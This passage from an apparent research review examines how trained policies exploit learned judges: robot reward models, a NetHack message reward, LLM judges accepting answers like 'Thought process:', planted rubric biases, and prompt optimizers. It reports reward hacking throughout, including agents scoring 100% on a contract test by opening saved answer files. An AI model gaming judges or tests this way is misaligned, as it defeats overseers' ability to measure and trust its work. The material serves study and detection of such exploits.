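| GPT-5.1 | 30% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 5% |
| RoboReward-8B | 11% | 4% |

The first column looks worse than the second partly because a single contradiction among many wordings is enough to count. Bigger models weren't reliably more consistent. The two dedicated RoboReward judges did better than nearly all the general models, but they had an advantage because the trajectories came from Lee and colleagues' test set, which draws on the same sources as RoboReward's training data.

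These rates don't show whether any one wording leads a judge to overrate a particular movement, which is the error a policy could exploit. But the benchmark's researchers report that when judges had to pick the best of several recorded trajectories, the less consistent judges picked worse ones, even when their average error was similar.

### The same error with different results

In Luo and colleagues' stacking experiments, the results depended heavily on the policy. The instruction was to place the bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube of nearly the same red also on the table. The starting policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy. It mostly chose a cube by position, so swapping the two cubes largely reversed which one it stacked.

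Robometer also gave higher scores to stacks built with the cube from the second position, whichever cube that was. When the decoy was in that position, wrong stacks averaged .67 and correct ones .55. When the target was there, correct stacks averaged .73 and wrong ones .52.

The policy learned to build whichever stack the judge, Robometer, scored higher. With the decoy in the second position, training with Robometer raised wrong stacks from 20% of attempts to 69%, while training on the simulator's record of success eliminated them. With the cubes swapped, training with Robometer also eliminated them.

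A third arrangement put the target back in the first position but mixed episodes with the near-red decoy and episodes with a clearly blue one. Robometer could tell blue from red, so the blue episodes pulled the policy towards the first position. Because the policy's choice of position was shared between both kinds of episode, wrong stacks disappeared even when the decoy was near-red. Robometer's error on the near-red scenes was unchanged, so whether the policy exploited it depended on the other scenes in the training mixture. In the two arrangements without exploitation, success rose to 88% and 84%.

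Luo and colleagues predicted all three results before training, using the tilt formula's condition that an outcome grows when it outscores its competitors. Their check has four steps:

1. Run the starting policy, for 120 to 512 attempts in their studies.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score all the attempts with the judge.
4. Compare the mean score of wrong-object failures with the mean score of the attempts they compete with. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

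In the stacking task, the policy chooses between two cubes, so the alternative to a wrong-object failure is a correct stack, whereas in the drawer task it could be any other kind of attempt.

| Task and reward | Mean score of wrong-object failures | Mean score of competitors | Wrong-object failures before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | .61 | .32 | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | .95 | .79 | 14% → 26% |
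| Drawer, Robometer's own recipe | .70 | .63 | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, second layout, Robometer | .70 | .34 | 17% → 20% |
| Stacking, decoy in second position | .67 | .55 | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, target in second position | .52 | .73 | 18% → 0% |

The check's predictions were correct in these six studies, the study with mixed decoys, and two more described below. Luo and colleagues made all nine predictions before training, except those for the two drawer studies that used Robometer's unmodified success score.

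Nine out of nine is good evidence for the rule, but the nine studies are not fully independent, because four of the drawer studies start from the same policy and all nine come from two tasks. The result also depends heavily on the choice of competitors. With the target in the second position, wrong stacks averaged .52 and all attempts together averaged .34, so the drawer version of the rule would have wrongly predicted a rise. A user therefore has to understand what the policy is choosing between. The user also has to anticipate the failure, because the check only covers labelled failures.

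The formula predicted the size of the effect less accurately. For Robometer on the first drawer layout, it predicted that wrong-object failures would rise by 7.2 points, and over eight runs they rose by 10.2. For the control reward, it predicted that these failures would fall by 2.5 points, but they rose by 1.9, which could be chance.

### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues then tried to remove the error from the reward. In a wrong-object failure, the policy earns its score by moving something the instruction doesn't name. So after each simulated attempt, they restored the saved state for each of the eight frames, put every unnamed object back where it had started, and rendered the frames again. The robot and the middle drawer stayed as they were in each saved state. If the robot had opened only the upper drawer, the edited frames showed it next to a cabinet whose upper drawer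 hadn't moved. Robometer then scored the edited frames with the same instruction.

This lowered the mean score of wrong-object failures on the drawer task from .61 to .19, below the overall mean of .27. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, it lowered the mean from .67 to .01. The check predicted no increase in either case. After training, wrong-object failures on the drawer task had risen by 1.9 points and success by 14.1, almost the same as with the simulator's own measure. In stacking, all three policies ended with no wrong stacks, and success rose from 19% to 82%.

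Luo and colleagues confirmed that the reset was responsible by rendering the scene a second time without moving anything back. The policies exploited the judge as before. Two of the three stacking runs each ended with one success in 128 attempts.

Simpler fixes worked less well:

- **Giving no reward if any unnamed object moved.** On the drawer task, 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had nudged another drawer by more than a millimeter. Training on this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.
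- **Subtracting the score for the wrong instruction.** The idea was to reward only what "open the middle drawer" earns beyond "open the top drawer". Because the judge largely ignores which drawer the instruction names, the difference ranked wrong-object failures *above* most successes.
- **Training more gently.** Wrong-object failures grew at every checkpoint as the policy moved away from its starting point, so stopping sooner only meant fewer of them.

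Another approach did work but needed labels. Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognize success from 384 attempts that the simulator had labelled. On the second drawer layout, multiplying Robometer's score by the classifier's raised success by 15.5 points without increasing wrong-object failures. The classifier alone raised success by 15.8 points, so Robometer added no measurable benefit.

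Re-rendering needs no labels, but it requires a list of the objects the instruction names. It also hides side effects. A policy that opens the right drawer and knocks over a glass would get the same reward as one that leaves the glass standing, because the glass is upright again in the frames the judge receives. That is acceptable when only the choice of drawer matters, but less so in a kitchen, where side effects matter too.

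The method has been tested on two simulated tasks, with three training runs on each, and on one physical task. It needs a simulator that can restore a saved state, so it can't be used while a robot learns in the real world, but a robot can still benefit if it is first trained in simulation. On the physical cabinet, the three policies trained with re-rendered frames opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the ordinary Robometer policies. Both groups succeeded about as often.

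## Can text win undeserved reward from a chat-model judge?

Text can win undeserved reward from a chat-model judge, sometimes even when it has almost no content. In one training run, a language model stopped solving problems and wrote only phrases such as "Thought process:", which its judge marked as correct. Exploitation is harder for an agent whose judge reads descriptions of events, because the agent must first make those events happen.

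### Rewarding an agent for the messages it triggers

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023) trained agents to play NetHack, a game about exploring a randomly generated dungeon, fighting monsters and collecting items. On 10–20% of its screens, the game displays a short message such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!" The judge received only these messages. The agent couldn't write them, but its actions could trigger them.

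The method has three steps:

1. A language model compares messages. The researchers took 500,000 pairs of screens from an earlier agent's games. For each pair, Llama 2, an open chat model with 70 billion parameters, chose the better message or neither. Its prompt told it to prefer players who raise their score, for instance by killing monsters or collecting gold.
2. A small network learns these preferences. It reads one message and gives it a score *r*. Training adjusts the scores so that exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂)) predicts how likely Llama 2 is to choose the first message over the second.
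3. An agent trains with PPO on the small network's scores, either alone or together with the game's own reward. Llama 2 plays no further part.

The agent doesn't receive the raw score. Its reward for a message is

*r* / *N*³ if *r* is at least ε, and 0 otherwise,

where ε is the median score and *N* is the number of times the message has appeared so far in the episode.

The threshold ε removes the reward for the lower half of messages, which reduces noise from Llama 2's less reliable choices. It can't correct scores that are too high, and the researchers noticed that Llama 2 tended to favor longer messages. The threshold also discards useful low scores. Messages about kicking the player's kitten had some of the lowest scores, but after thresholding they earn zero, like every other message in the lower half.

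Dividing by *N*³ limits the reward for repetition. "The door opens." was among the highest-scoring messages, so without the division an agent might earn reward indefinitely by opening and closing one door. With it, the second appearance of a message earns an eighth as much as the first, and the third a twenty-seventh. Even endless repetition would add only about 20% to the reward for the first appearance. BiMI, the remedy for similarity judges, also reduces the reward for common successes, but it counts them over a whole round of training. *N* restarts with every episode, so a useful action keeps its value from one game to the next.

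Klissarov and colleagues varied both settings on the task of maximizing the game score. Performance held up across a wide range of values but suffered when they removed the count. Without it, the agent got stuck in endless loops of seeking out objects such as armor and weapons. Llama 2 favored interacting with these objects, which helps a human player, but this version of the game gave the agent no action for using them. A human expert would probably have agreed with Llama 2's choices, so comparing the two would not have revealed the problem.

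With the discount in place, agents trained only on the message reward got higher game scores than agents trained on the game score. They also killed their pet less often, about 33% of the time compared with 99% for agents trained on the score, which gives points for killing it. In this respect, the judge's reward was closer than the game score to what most people would want.

Some high-scoring messages are still suspiciously easy to trigger. When the researchers told Llama 2 to prefer players who collect gold, one of the messages that rose most in rank was "In what direction?", which the game asks when an action needs a direction. But the resulting agent collected 106% more gold than one trained using a prompt without advice about the game, so this error didn't stop it from learning the task.

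### An agent that hallucinated its goal

The best-known result in *Motif* isn't exploitation of a language model, although it looks like it. The task was to find the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down in the dungeon. The game gave a reward of 50 for this, and the researchers added the message reward to it. The agent completed the task in about 30% of episodes, although no earlier method had made meaningful progress on it without human demonstrations.

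Yet the agent almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose corpse causes hallucinations. It killed and ate the mold, then stayed near another monster without attacking. While the player hallucinates, monsters look like other characters. When the nearby monster happened to look like the oracle, the game marked the task complete.

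The agent exploited the game's own check, not an error in Llama 2's preferences. The check relied on how a nearby character appeared to the player. The message reward still helped by teaching the agent to fight and survive long enough to use the trick. Agents trained only on the game's reward for this task never found it. Klissarov and colleagues use the term "misalignment by composition" for cases where two rewards that each produce acceptable behavior alone produce bad behavior when combined.

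The outcome also depended on the wording of Llama 2's prompt. With a reworded prompt of nearly the same meaning, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and find the real oracle. In a control task, success counted only if the agent wasn't hallucinating. Agents trained with both rewards still solved it, though less often, so the message reward could help with the intended task as well as with the trick.

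### Answers with nothing in them

A language model can win undeserved reward much more easily, since it writes the text that the judge reads. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response with a reference answer and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. During training, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words), and its KL divergence from the starting policy rose sharply. The policy was now writing only "Solution", "Thought process:" or "Let's solve this problem step by step.", which the judge consistently accepted as correct.

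To find out whether other judges made the same error, the researchers tested ten such responses on five sets of questions. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others were the three phrases from the failed run and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. None of the ten answers a question, so every acceptance is a false positive. The table compares these results with each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, a standard test of judges that are given a reference answer.

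| Judge | Empty answers accepted, average | Highest rate for one response on one question set | Accuracy on VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 81% | 95% | 93% |
| Llama 3 8B | 77% | 92% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67% | 91% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 54% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% | 31% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12% | 58% | 95% |
| General-Verifier | 10% | 87% | 68% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6% | 37% | 96% |
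| Multi-sub RM | 1% | 12% | 95% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 3% | 94% |

Accuracy on VerifyBench barely reveals this problem. Qwen2.5-72B and Multi-sub RM differ by about one percentage point in accuracy, yet one accepts two-thirds of the empty answers and the other about one in a hundred. Averages across question sets can also mislead, because a judge's error rate can vary widely between sets. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a colon as the answer to 1% of questions in a mix of factual and commonsense questions, but to 54% of the problems in MATH, a set of high-school mathematics problems.

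These rates help explain why a policy might stop solving problems. Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Solution" for about 90% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, so a policy that wrote nothing else would get more reward there than one that solved 80% of them. On hard problems, an empty answer can be reinforced even if the judge rarely accepts it, because GRPO gives it a large advantage whenever it is the only accepted answer in its group. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted "Solution" for 38% of problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, while a weak policy might solve far fewer.

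The phrases were also easy for the policy to find. A model that reasons step by step often opens its responses with something similar, so the policy only had to stop writing sooner. However, how often a pattern appears at the start of training only partly determines which exploit the policy learns.

The collapsed run shows a policy exploiting one judge, but the table gives only error rates for the others. The general-purpose models in the test date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may reject these phrases. However, a fixed list is a weak test because the policy can find its own wording. Zhao and colleagues automatically searched for phrases similar in meaning to those they already knew, and GPT-4o accepted one of these, "mental process", for 16% of the grade-school problems.

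Changes to the judge's prompt had mixed effects. In one experiment, asking the judge to reason before its verdict and taking a majority vote over five attempts lowered the average acceptance rate from 67% to 51% for Qwen2.5-72B but raised it from 13% to 40% for Qwen2.5-7B. Leaving the question out of the prompt worked better. Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate for empty answers fell from 88% to zero on the grade-school problems, but only from 62% to 50% on general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to assess answers properly.

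### When fine-tuning removes the error, and when it creates one

Multi-sub RM and Master-RM-7B both start from Qwen2.5-7B and learned from 160,000 answers to questions in several subjects. Qwen2.5-72B, the judge in the collapsed run, labeled these answers. Multi-sub RM grades ordinary answers well and accepts empty ones much less often than Qwen2.5-72B does.

To train Master-RM, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 worthless answers to the training data. They had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled it wrong. A typical example says that the solution requires finding two sets and then their intersection, but doesn't find them. The researchers made sure that none of the ten test phrases appeared among these examples, so the near-zero acceptance rates are not just due to memorizing the phrases. But the test phrases are openings or punctuation,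 so they still resemble the new training examples. Other misleading text might work, such as a claim at the end of an answer that the writer has checked it. The researchers leave that for future work.

Fine-tuning can also make a judge easier to exploit. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) studies how to check mathematical answers when simple rules reject too many correct ones. In its set-up, a rule checks each answer first, and a language model judges only those the rule rejects. A correct answer in an unusual form can therefore still earn reward. But the model also receives nearly all the wrong answers, so a false positive rewards an answer that the rule had correctly rejected.

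The researchers first tested judges on a fixed set of answers that the rule had rejected. Larger models did better, and written reasoning helped with complicated cases. A judge fine-tuned to check answers was more accurate on this test than the model it came from, so the researchers would have chosen it on accuracy alone. But when they used the judges in training, the policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge and not the original.

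Zhao and colleagues' results fit with this. General-Verifier, another judge fine-tuned to check answers, accepted "Thought process:" for 87% of the AIME problems, while Multi-sub RM never did. Fine-tuning can therefore produce a judge that accepts such text or one that rejects it. The success of Master-RM suggests that the choice of wrong answers in the training data matters a great deal, because a judge trained only on serious attempts has had little training in rejecting a blank space.

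### Flattery, keywords and tidy structure

Tasks such as writing or giving health advice often have no single reference answer, so the judge instead receives a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. A policy can then earn a high score by satisfying the exact wording of the criteria while its answers get worse overall. *RubricArmor* (2026) notes this failure in its review of earlier work. When this happens, the judge may be applying the rubric correctly, and the problem is that the rubric is incomplete.

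The judge can also reward things that the rubric never mentions. Studying this is difficult because real judges have many biases at once, and nobody knows the true quality of an open-ended answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted a known bias in the reward:

reward = ordinary score + 0.5 × bonus.

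One copy of Qwen3.5-27B used the rubric to give each answer an ordinary score. Another copy checked for a particular feature and set the bonus to 1 if it found the feature and to 0 otherwise. The bonus was large, since the researchers counted an answer as successful if its ordinary score was above 0.5.

They planted four biases, one at a time: particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed structure. For each bias, they trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO separately on two task sets, making eight combinations. VerInstruct tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, and HealthBench contains health questions.

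The policy exploited the planted bias in six of the eight combinations. Wang and colleagues tracked the average gap between the reward and the ordinary score, and the share of top-scoring answers that contained the planted feature. They dated the start of exploitation to the step when both had passed a threshold. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often. The table also gives each policy's post-training score on a benchmark for the same kind of task (IFBench for instructions and HealthBench for health).

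| Tasks | Planted bias | What spread in the answers | Step when exploitation began | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Words | Repeated use of "empower" | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Structure | A rigid three-part layout | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | A closing note saying the answer met the requirements | 478 | 23.7 |
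| Health | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| Health | Tone | Polite or reassuring closings | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Words | Stock closing phrases | 91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | A closing note saying the answer met the user's needs | 460 | 36.1 |

Before training, the policy scored 31.7 on the instruction benchmark and 42.8 on the health one. Every policy that exploited a bias did worse than the policy trained without one. But two of the three health policies still scored slightly higher than the starting model, so comparing scores before and after training would have missed their exploitation.

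Self-praise was the slowest exploit to appear and the most damaging, ending with the lowest benchmark score on both sets of tasks. It took more than 450 steps to take hold on each set, so a shorter training run would have shown no sign of it. Features that already tended to accompany good answers early in training took hold sooner.

Exploitation usually spread quickly once it began. The exception was the three-part layout, whose share among top-scoring answers took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%. When the researchers directly asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the layout in 66% of attempts and each of the other three features in at least 95%. A weak policy may therefore fail to fully exploit a judge's error because it can't reliably produce what the judge rewards.

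The two combinations without exploitation were phrases of blessing on the instruction tasks and the fixed structure on the health questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features were too rare in those settings for the policy to discover in the time available.

Checking the results with another language model could have been misleading. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares pairs of answers, the instruction policy that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5, while the one trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge rewards some of the patterns the policies had learned.

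These experiments show what happens when a judge has a large, consistent bias. They don't show how often real judges have one, and a real bias may be smaller or harder for the policy to separate from genuine quality. The researchers also tried bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, and the features that had been slow to take hold were still slower than the others. The researchers cite several ordinary training projects that have reported long-winded answers, self-praise and flattery, so the planted biases resemble problems developers have already seen.

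### Spotting exploitation in the training log

Outside such an experiment, nobody has the score without the bias. Wang and colleagues therefore built a detector that uses only data a developer would have, namely the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards from each training step. The detector is a language model with tools for reading and analysing the log. It compares early answers with late ones, generates a hypothesis about what has changed, and counts how often the suspected feature appears. It then narrows down the step at which the feature began to spread.

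The best version detected exploitation in all six runs and placed its start within 20 steps of the reference on average. Its largest error was 82 steps, for the three-part layout. The reference for that layout is also uncertain, because the start ranges from step 301 to step 443 depending on the threshold.

General-purpose coding agents given the same log also noticed exploitation in every run, but they were less accurate about when it began. One version dated the start of self-praise on the health questions to step 158 instead of 460. A simpler monitor, which checked three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. Giving it the rewards as well didn't help. A single answer that ends with a reassuring phrase looks normal, and the problem becomes clear only when such endings spread during training.

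All six runs contained exploitation, so this comparison doesn't show how often the detector would raise a false alarm. Every exploit was also visible in the wording or layout. A policy that learned to make plausible factual errors might be much harder to catch, since someone would have to check the facts.

### The same pressure without training

A policy's prompt can also adapt to a judge while its weights stay fixed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running systems that review contracts and code. In these systems, one language model rewrites another's prompt, and the new prompt replaces the old one if it scores better. This selects for whatever the judge rewards, much as reinforcement learning does.

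In one case, an agent had to find faulty contract clauses and explain what was wrong with them. A judge compared each explanation with a human reviewer's and gave heavy weight to certain standard terms. An optimizer changed the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with boilerplate full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in identifying faults stayed the same.

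Wahi may go too far in calling the whole gain camouflage. Elsewhere in the report, the same type of judge fails a correct explanation because it lacks a standard phrase. Some of the explanations that passed after the change may therefore have been correct before it, in which case the boilerplate corrected a false negative. Precision at finding faults doesn't measure the quality of the explanations, so it can't settle this. The test sets for this kind of contract work also had fewer than 20 cases each, so the increase may represent only about ten explanations. The case is good evidence that an optimizer can find the vocabulary a judge rewards by itself, but it doesn't show how much of the reward was undeserved.

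Wahi also reports that agents scored 100% on a contract test by opening saved files containing the expected answers. Without access to those files, the same system scored 68.1%. As with the hallucinated oracle, the agents exploited the surrounding set-up, and a more accurate judge would not have prevented it.

In separate experiments, researchers tried to improve a judge that scored code quality from 1 to 5. The judge could overrate tidy code. It gave a robustness score of 4 to a service that would run out of memory under sustained load, while a human expert gave the service a 1. It also gave a 4 to a library that contained real passwords and silently discarded every error, and it praised the error handling as defensive.

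Wahi tuned the judge's prompt on 15 code directories until its scores exactly matched the human scores in 80% of cases. On the full set of 54 directories, the same prompt matched the reference scores in only 51.9%. If its results on the original 15 stayed the same, it agreed on 16 of the other 39, or 41%. The 80% figure overstated how reliable the judge would be elsewhere because the prompt was tuned on the same small set used to measure its accuracy, not because a policy was exploiting the judge.

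The comparison isn't entirely fair to the judge, because humans scored only the first 15 directories. The reference scores for the other 39 came from a second language model that Wahi tuned to give scores close to the human ones. Some of the disagreement on those 39 may come from the second model's errors.

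## Does exploitation grow as the policy outgrows the judge?

Exploitation doesn't reliably grow with the size of the policy. Across experiments, larger policies have exploited their rewards more than, less than, or about as much as smaller ones. The size of the judge has a more consistent effect. Within a model family, larger judges are usually harder to exploit. However, no policy in these experiments had more than 32 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the most capable models.

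### What makes a policy or a judge strong

One policy can be stronger than another in several ways. It can have more parameters, train for more steps, move further from its starting point (measured by KL divergence), or explore a wider range of behavior. These don't always increase together. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with language models, a policy with 6 billion parameters moved less far from its starting point than one with 1.2 billion did in the same number of steps.

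The other kinds of strength may not matter if a policy doesn't explore. For one check, Lyu and colleagues built a judge to accept one kind of wrong answer. One policy gave such answers only 5 times in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the error.

A judge's capacity depends on its size, how much data it was trained on, and perhaps whether it reasons in writing before giving a verdict. Size is the easiest to vary, and in the CLIP experiments larger encoders made better judges. But comparing parameter counts is a crude way to tell whether a policy has outgrown its judge, because writing a good story and recognizing one are different skills.

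### When larger agents found the loophole

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that more capable agents often did worse on the true goal. They wrote nine flawed reward formulas for four simulations: road traffic, a COVID epidemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. None of the rewards came from a language or vision model. For each flawed formula, they trained agents with networks that differed in size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, then scored them with a second formula that measured the true goal.

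Larger agents generally earned more of the flawed reward, but in five of the nine cases they earned less of the true reward. In four of those five, the true reward fell abruptly once the network passed a certain size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

The clearest example is in the traffic simulation. The true goal was a short average commute, but the flawed formula rewarded a high average speed. The agent controlled a car that had to merge from a ramp onto a busy highway. Small networks merged the car, which slowed the other cars slightly. Large networks stopped it on the ramp, which kept the highway traffic moving but left the car's passengers stuck there. This raised the average speed but also lengthened the average commute.

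Making the policy stronger in other ways had similar effects. In one version of Riverraid, more training steps raised both rewards at first and then lowered the true one. Giving the traffic agent finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the flawed reward stayed about the same. In the epidemic task, giving the agent better information about infections lowered the true reward slightly.

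But strength didn't always hurt. Another version of Riverraid rewarded agents for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and collected more points at checkpoints, so both rewards rose. (Some agents also found a bug that held the plane still while the game ran on.)

A more capable agent gets closer to whatever behavior the reward formula scores highest. In the traffic case, that behavior was parking a car on a ramp, which small networks didn't find. In the shooting game, it was skilled flying. A learned judge is less predictable than a formula because its errors are scattered across many kinds of output and change as the judge gets larger.

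### How far a policy can move before quality falls

Gao and colleagues measured this for judges trained on preferences. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labelers to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those comparisons. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model, without a KL penalty, and used the large model as the reference measure.

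The reference score first rose and then fell. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let *R* be the gain in the reference score. Two formulas fitted the curves well:

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*).

Here α describes how much quality the policy gains as it starts to move, and β describes how quickly that gain diminishes. (This β is not the weight of a KL penalty.) Overoptimization begins where the derivative is zero. For best-of-*n*, this is at *d* = α / (2β), where the gain is α² / (4β). For reinforcement learning, it is at *d* = exp(α/β − 1).

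Larger reward models had a smaller β. In the reinforcement learning runs, a single value of α fitted every size, so a larger reward model changed only how quickly the gain diminished. For best-of-*n*, halving β with α unchanged would double both the distance to the peak and its height. The peak would then occur at four times the KL divergence, because *d* is the square root of the KL divergence.

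Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula from data with *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right close to the starting policy, because it implies an infinitely steep improvement there.

More training data for the judge also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Beyond that, more comparisons raised reference scores and reduced overoptimization. Using four times as many new comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times made no difference.

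Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how far a policy should move for a given amount of data. They assume that the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Someone who could recognize the best of *N* random answers would gain roughly σ√(2 log *N*) by picking it. A policy that moves by a KL divergence of *K* can choose among roughly exp(*K*) answers, so it can gain at most σ√(2*K*).

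The judge's data sets a separate limit. *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* different answers, and only a fraction *p* of those will be relevant to a given prompt. The data contains no information about any other answer, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. Together, the two limits give

gain ≤ σ √(2 × the smaller of *K* and log(1 + 2*pM*)).

Once *K* reaches the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy can't raise quality and may lower it. Because this limit grows logarithmically, doubling the number of comparisons raises it by only about 0.7 nats of KL divergence. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 6 nats.

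Aouad and colleagues tested how a judge's performance depends on the amount of training data, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the reference measure of quality. The reference model compared pairs of answers from a fixed 4-billion-parameter model, and the researchers trained judges with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on *M* of these comparisons, with *M* between 600 and 300,000. The highest answer quality reached by selecting with each judge rose in line with √log *M*, which explained 97–99% of the variation. When they added noise that reversed about a third of the comparisons, √log *M* explained about 95–96%, and plain log *M* fitted about as well.

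The formula has no separate term for policy size, so size can matter only through the answers the policy starts with and how far training moves it. The experiment can't confirm this because the researchers didn't train any policies. They selected or reweighted answers from one fixed model, whereas training can produce answers that the original model would almost never write.

### Larger policies against the same judge

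Gao and colleagues trained policies of two sizes against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. The policies had 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, making them 100 and 500 times the size of the reward model. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, the larger policy did not overoptimize much faster. The reference score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between the reward model's score and the reference score was nearly the same. The larger policy gained less from training, but it had started with better answers.

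The study tested only two policy sizes, so it may have missed a trend. It mentions conflicting results from inside OpenAI, but those concern how much data a reward model needs, not policy size. It also warns that its models weren't capable enough to manipulate a judge deliberately, and that its formulas may fail for models that are.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reported that larger policies overoptimized less. The paper's main method, direct preference optimization (DPO), has no separate judge. It takes pairs of answers that people have already compared and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. An answer's implied reward is based on how much more probable it has become since training began.

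The researchers trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones. Under the same settings, the smallest model moved furthest from its starting point and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The largest was less prone to overoptimization and showed little or no decline under one variant of the method. The implied reward also depended more on length in the smaller models, and length is easy to learn from preference data.

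This doesn't show that a larger policy is safer against a given judge. In DPO the policy and the implied judge are the same network, so a larger model is both a stronger policy and a better judge.

### Does the gap matter, or only the judge?

Separating these possibilities requires varying the sizes of the policy and the judge independently. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) did this with policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. The judge received the problem and the policy's solution, but not the correct answer, and its confidence that the solution was right became the reward. Wang trained the policies with GRPO and no KL penalty.

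The table shows results for three Qwen2.5 judges. It compares acceptance rates at the start of training with those in steps 101–150, and accuracies at the start with those at step 150. Wang set each judge's threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers before training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, 0.5B policy | Wrong answers accepted, 1.5B policy | Accuracy, 0.5B policy | Accuracy, 1.5B policy |
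|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45% → 99% | 56% → 98% | 33% → 9% | 61% → 43% |
| 3B | 27% → 86% | 36% → 78% | 33% → 25% | 61% → 59% |
| 7B | 16% → 47% | 22% → 54% | 33% → 33% | 61% → 61% |

With either policy, the larger judge ended up accepting a much smaller share of wrong answers. Tripling the policy's size had much less effect, and the direction varied. The larger policy took slightly longer to exploit the 3B judge, but it exploited the 7B judge faster when measured by one threshold and about as fast as the smaller policy when measured by another.

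Wang also tested the idea that exploitation depends on the judge's lead over the policy. The measure of that lead was

logit(judge's AUROC) − logit(policy's accuracy),

where logit(*x*) is log(*x* / (1 − *x*)). The 3B judge had a lead of 2.40 over the small policy, while the 7B judge had a lead of only 1.49 over the larger one. If the lead determined the speed of exploitation, the small policy should have taken at least as long. But it reached the main threshold after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the larger policy. A second pair, which Wang had also chosen in advance, went the same way.

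That counts against the simplest version of the gap theory but doesn't settle the question. In a statistical comparison across all 12 combinations of policy and judge, Wang couldn't separate the effect of the judge's accuracy from that of its lead over the policy. The judge was larger than the policy in all but two combinations. One of the two exceptions paired the 1.5B policy with a 0.6B judge from a newer family, but that judge solved the problems about as well as the policy did. The policy exploited it no sooner than it exploited the 1.5B judge, so there was no sign that the judge's smaller size had an extra effect. Both judges ended up accepting nearly all wrong answers, so any difference between them couldn't show up in their final rates.

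Judge size was also a poor predictor of exploitation across model families. Wang measured how much each judge's false positives rose during training, as a share of the largest possible rise. With the small policy, the share was 37% for the 7B Qwen judge, 67% for an 8B Llama judge and 85% for a 7B OLMo judge.

Acceptance rose, but no combination raised average accuracy by more than four percentage points at any stage. When Wang rewarded the larger policy for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so that policy could have improved. The smaller policy showed no clear improvement even when rewarded for correct answers, so its lack of improvement under the judges isn't evidence against them.

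The exploits were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake, not empty phrases like "Thought process:". The 7B judge accepted one solution in which every step was right except the last, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31. A very small model can write a solution like that, which may be one reason extra policy size made so little difference.

The paper is a single-author preprint covering one task, with two to four runs per combination. Anthropic's Claude did the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction.

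### Judging stories

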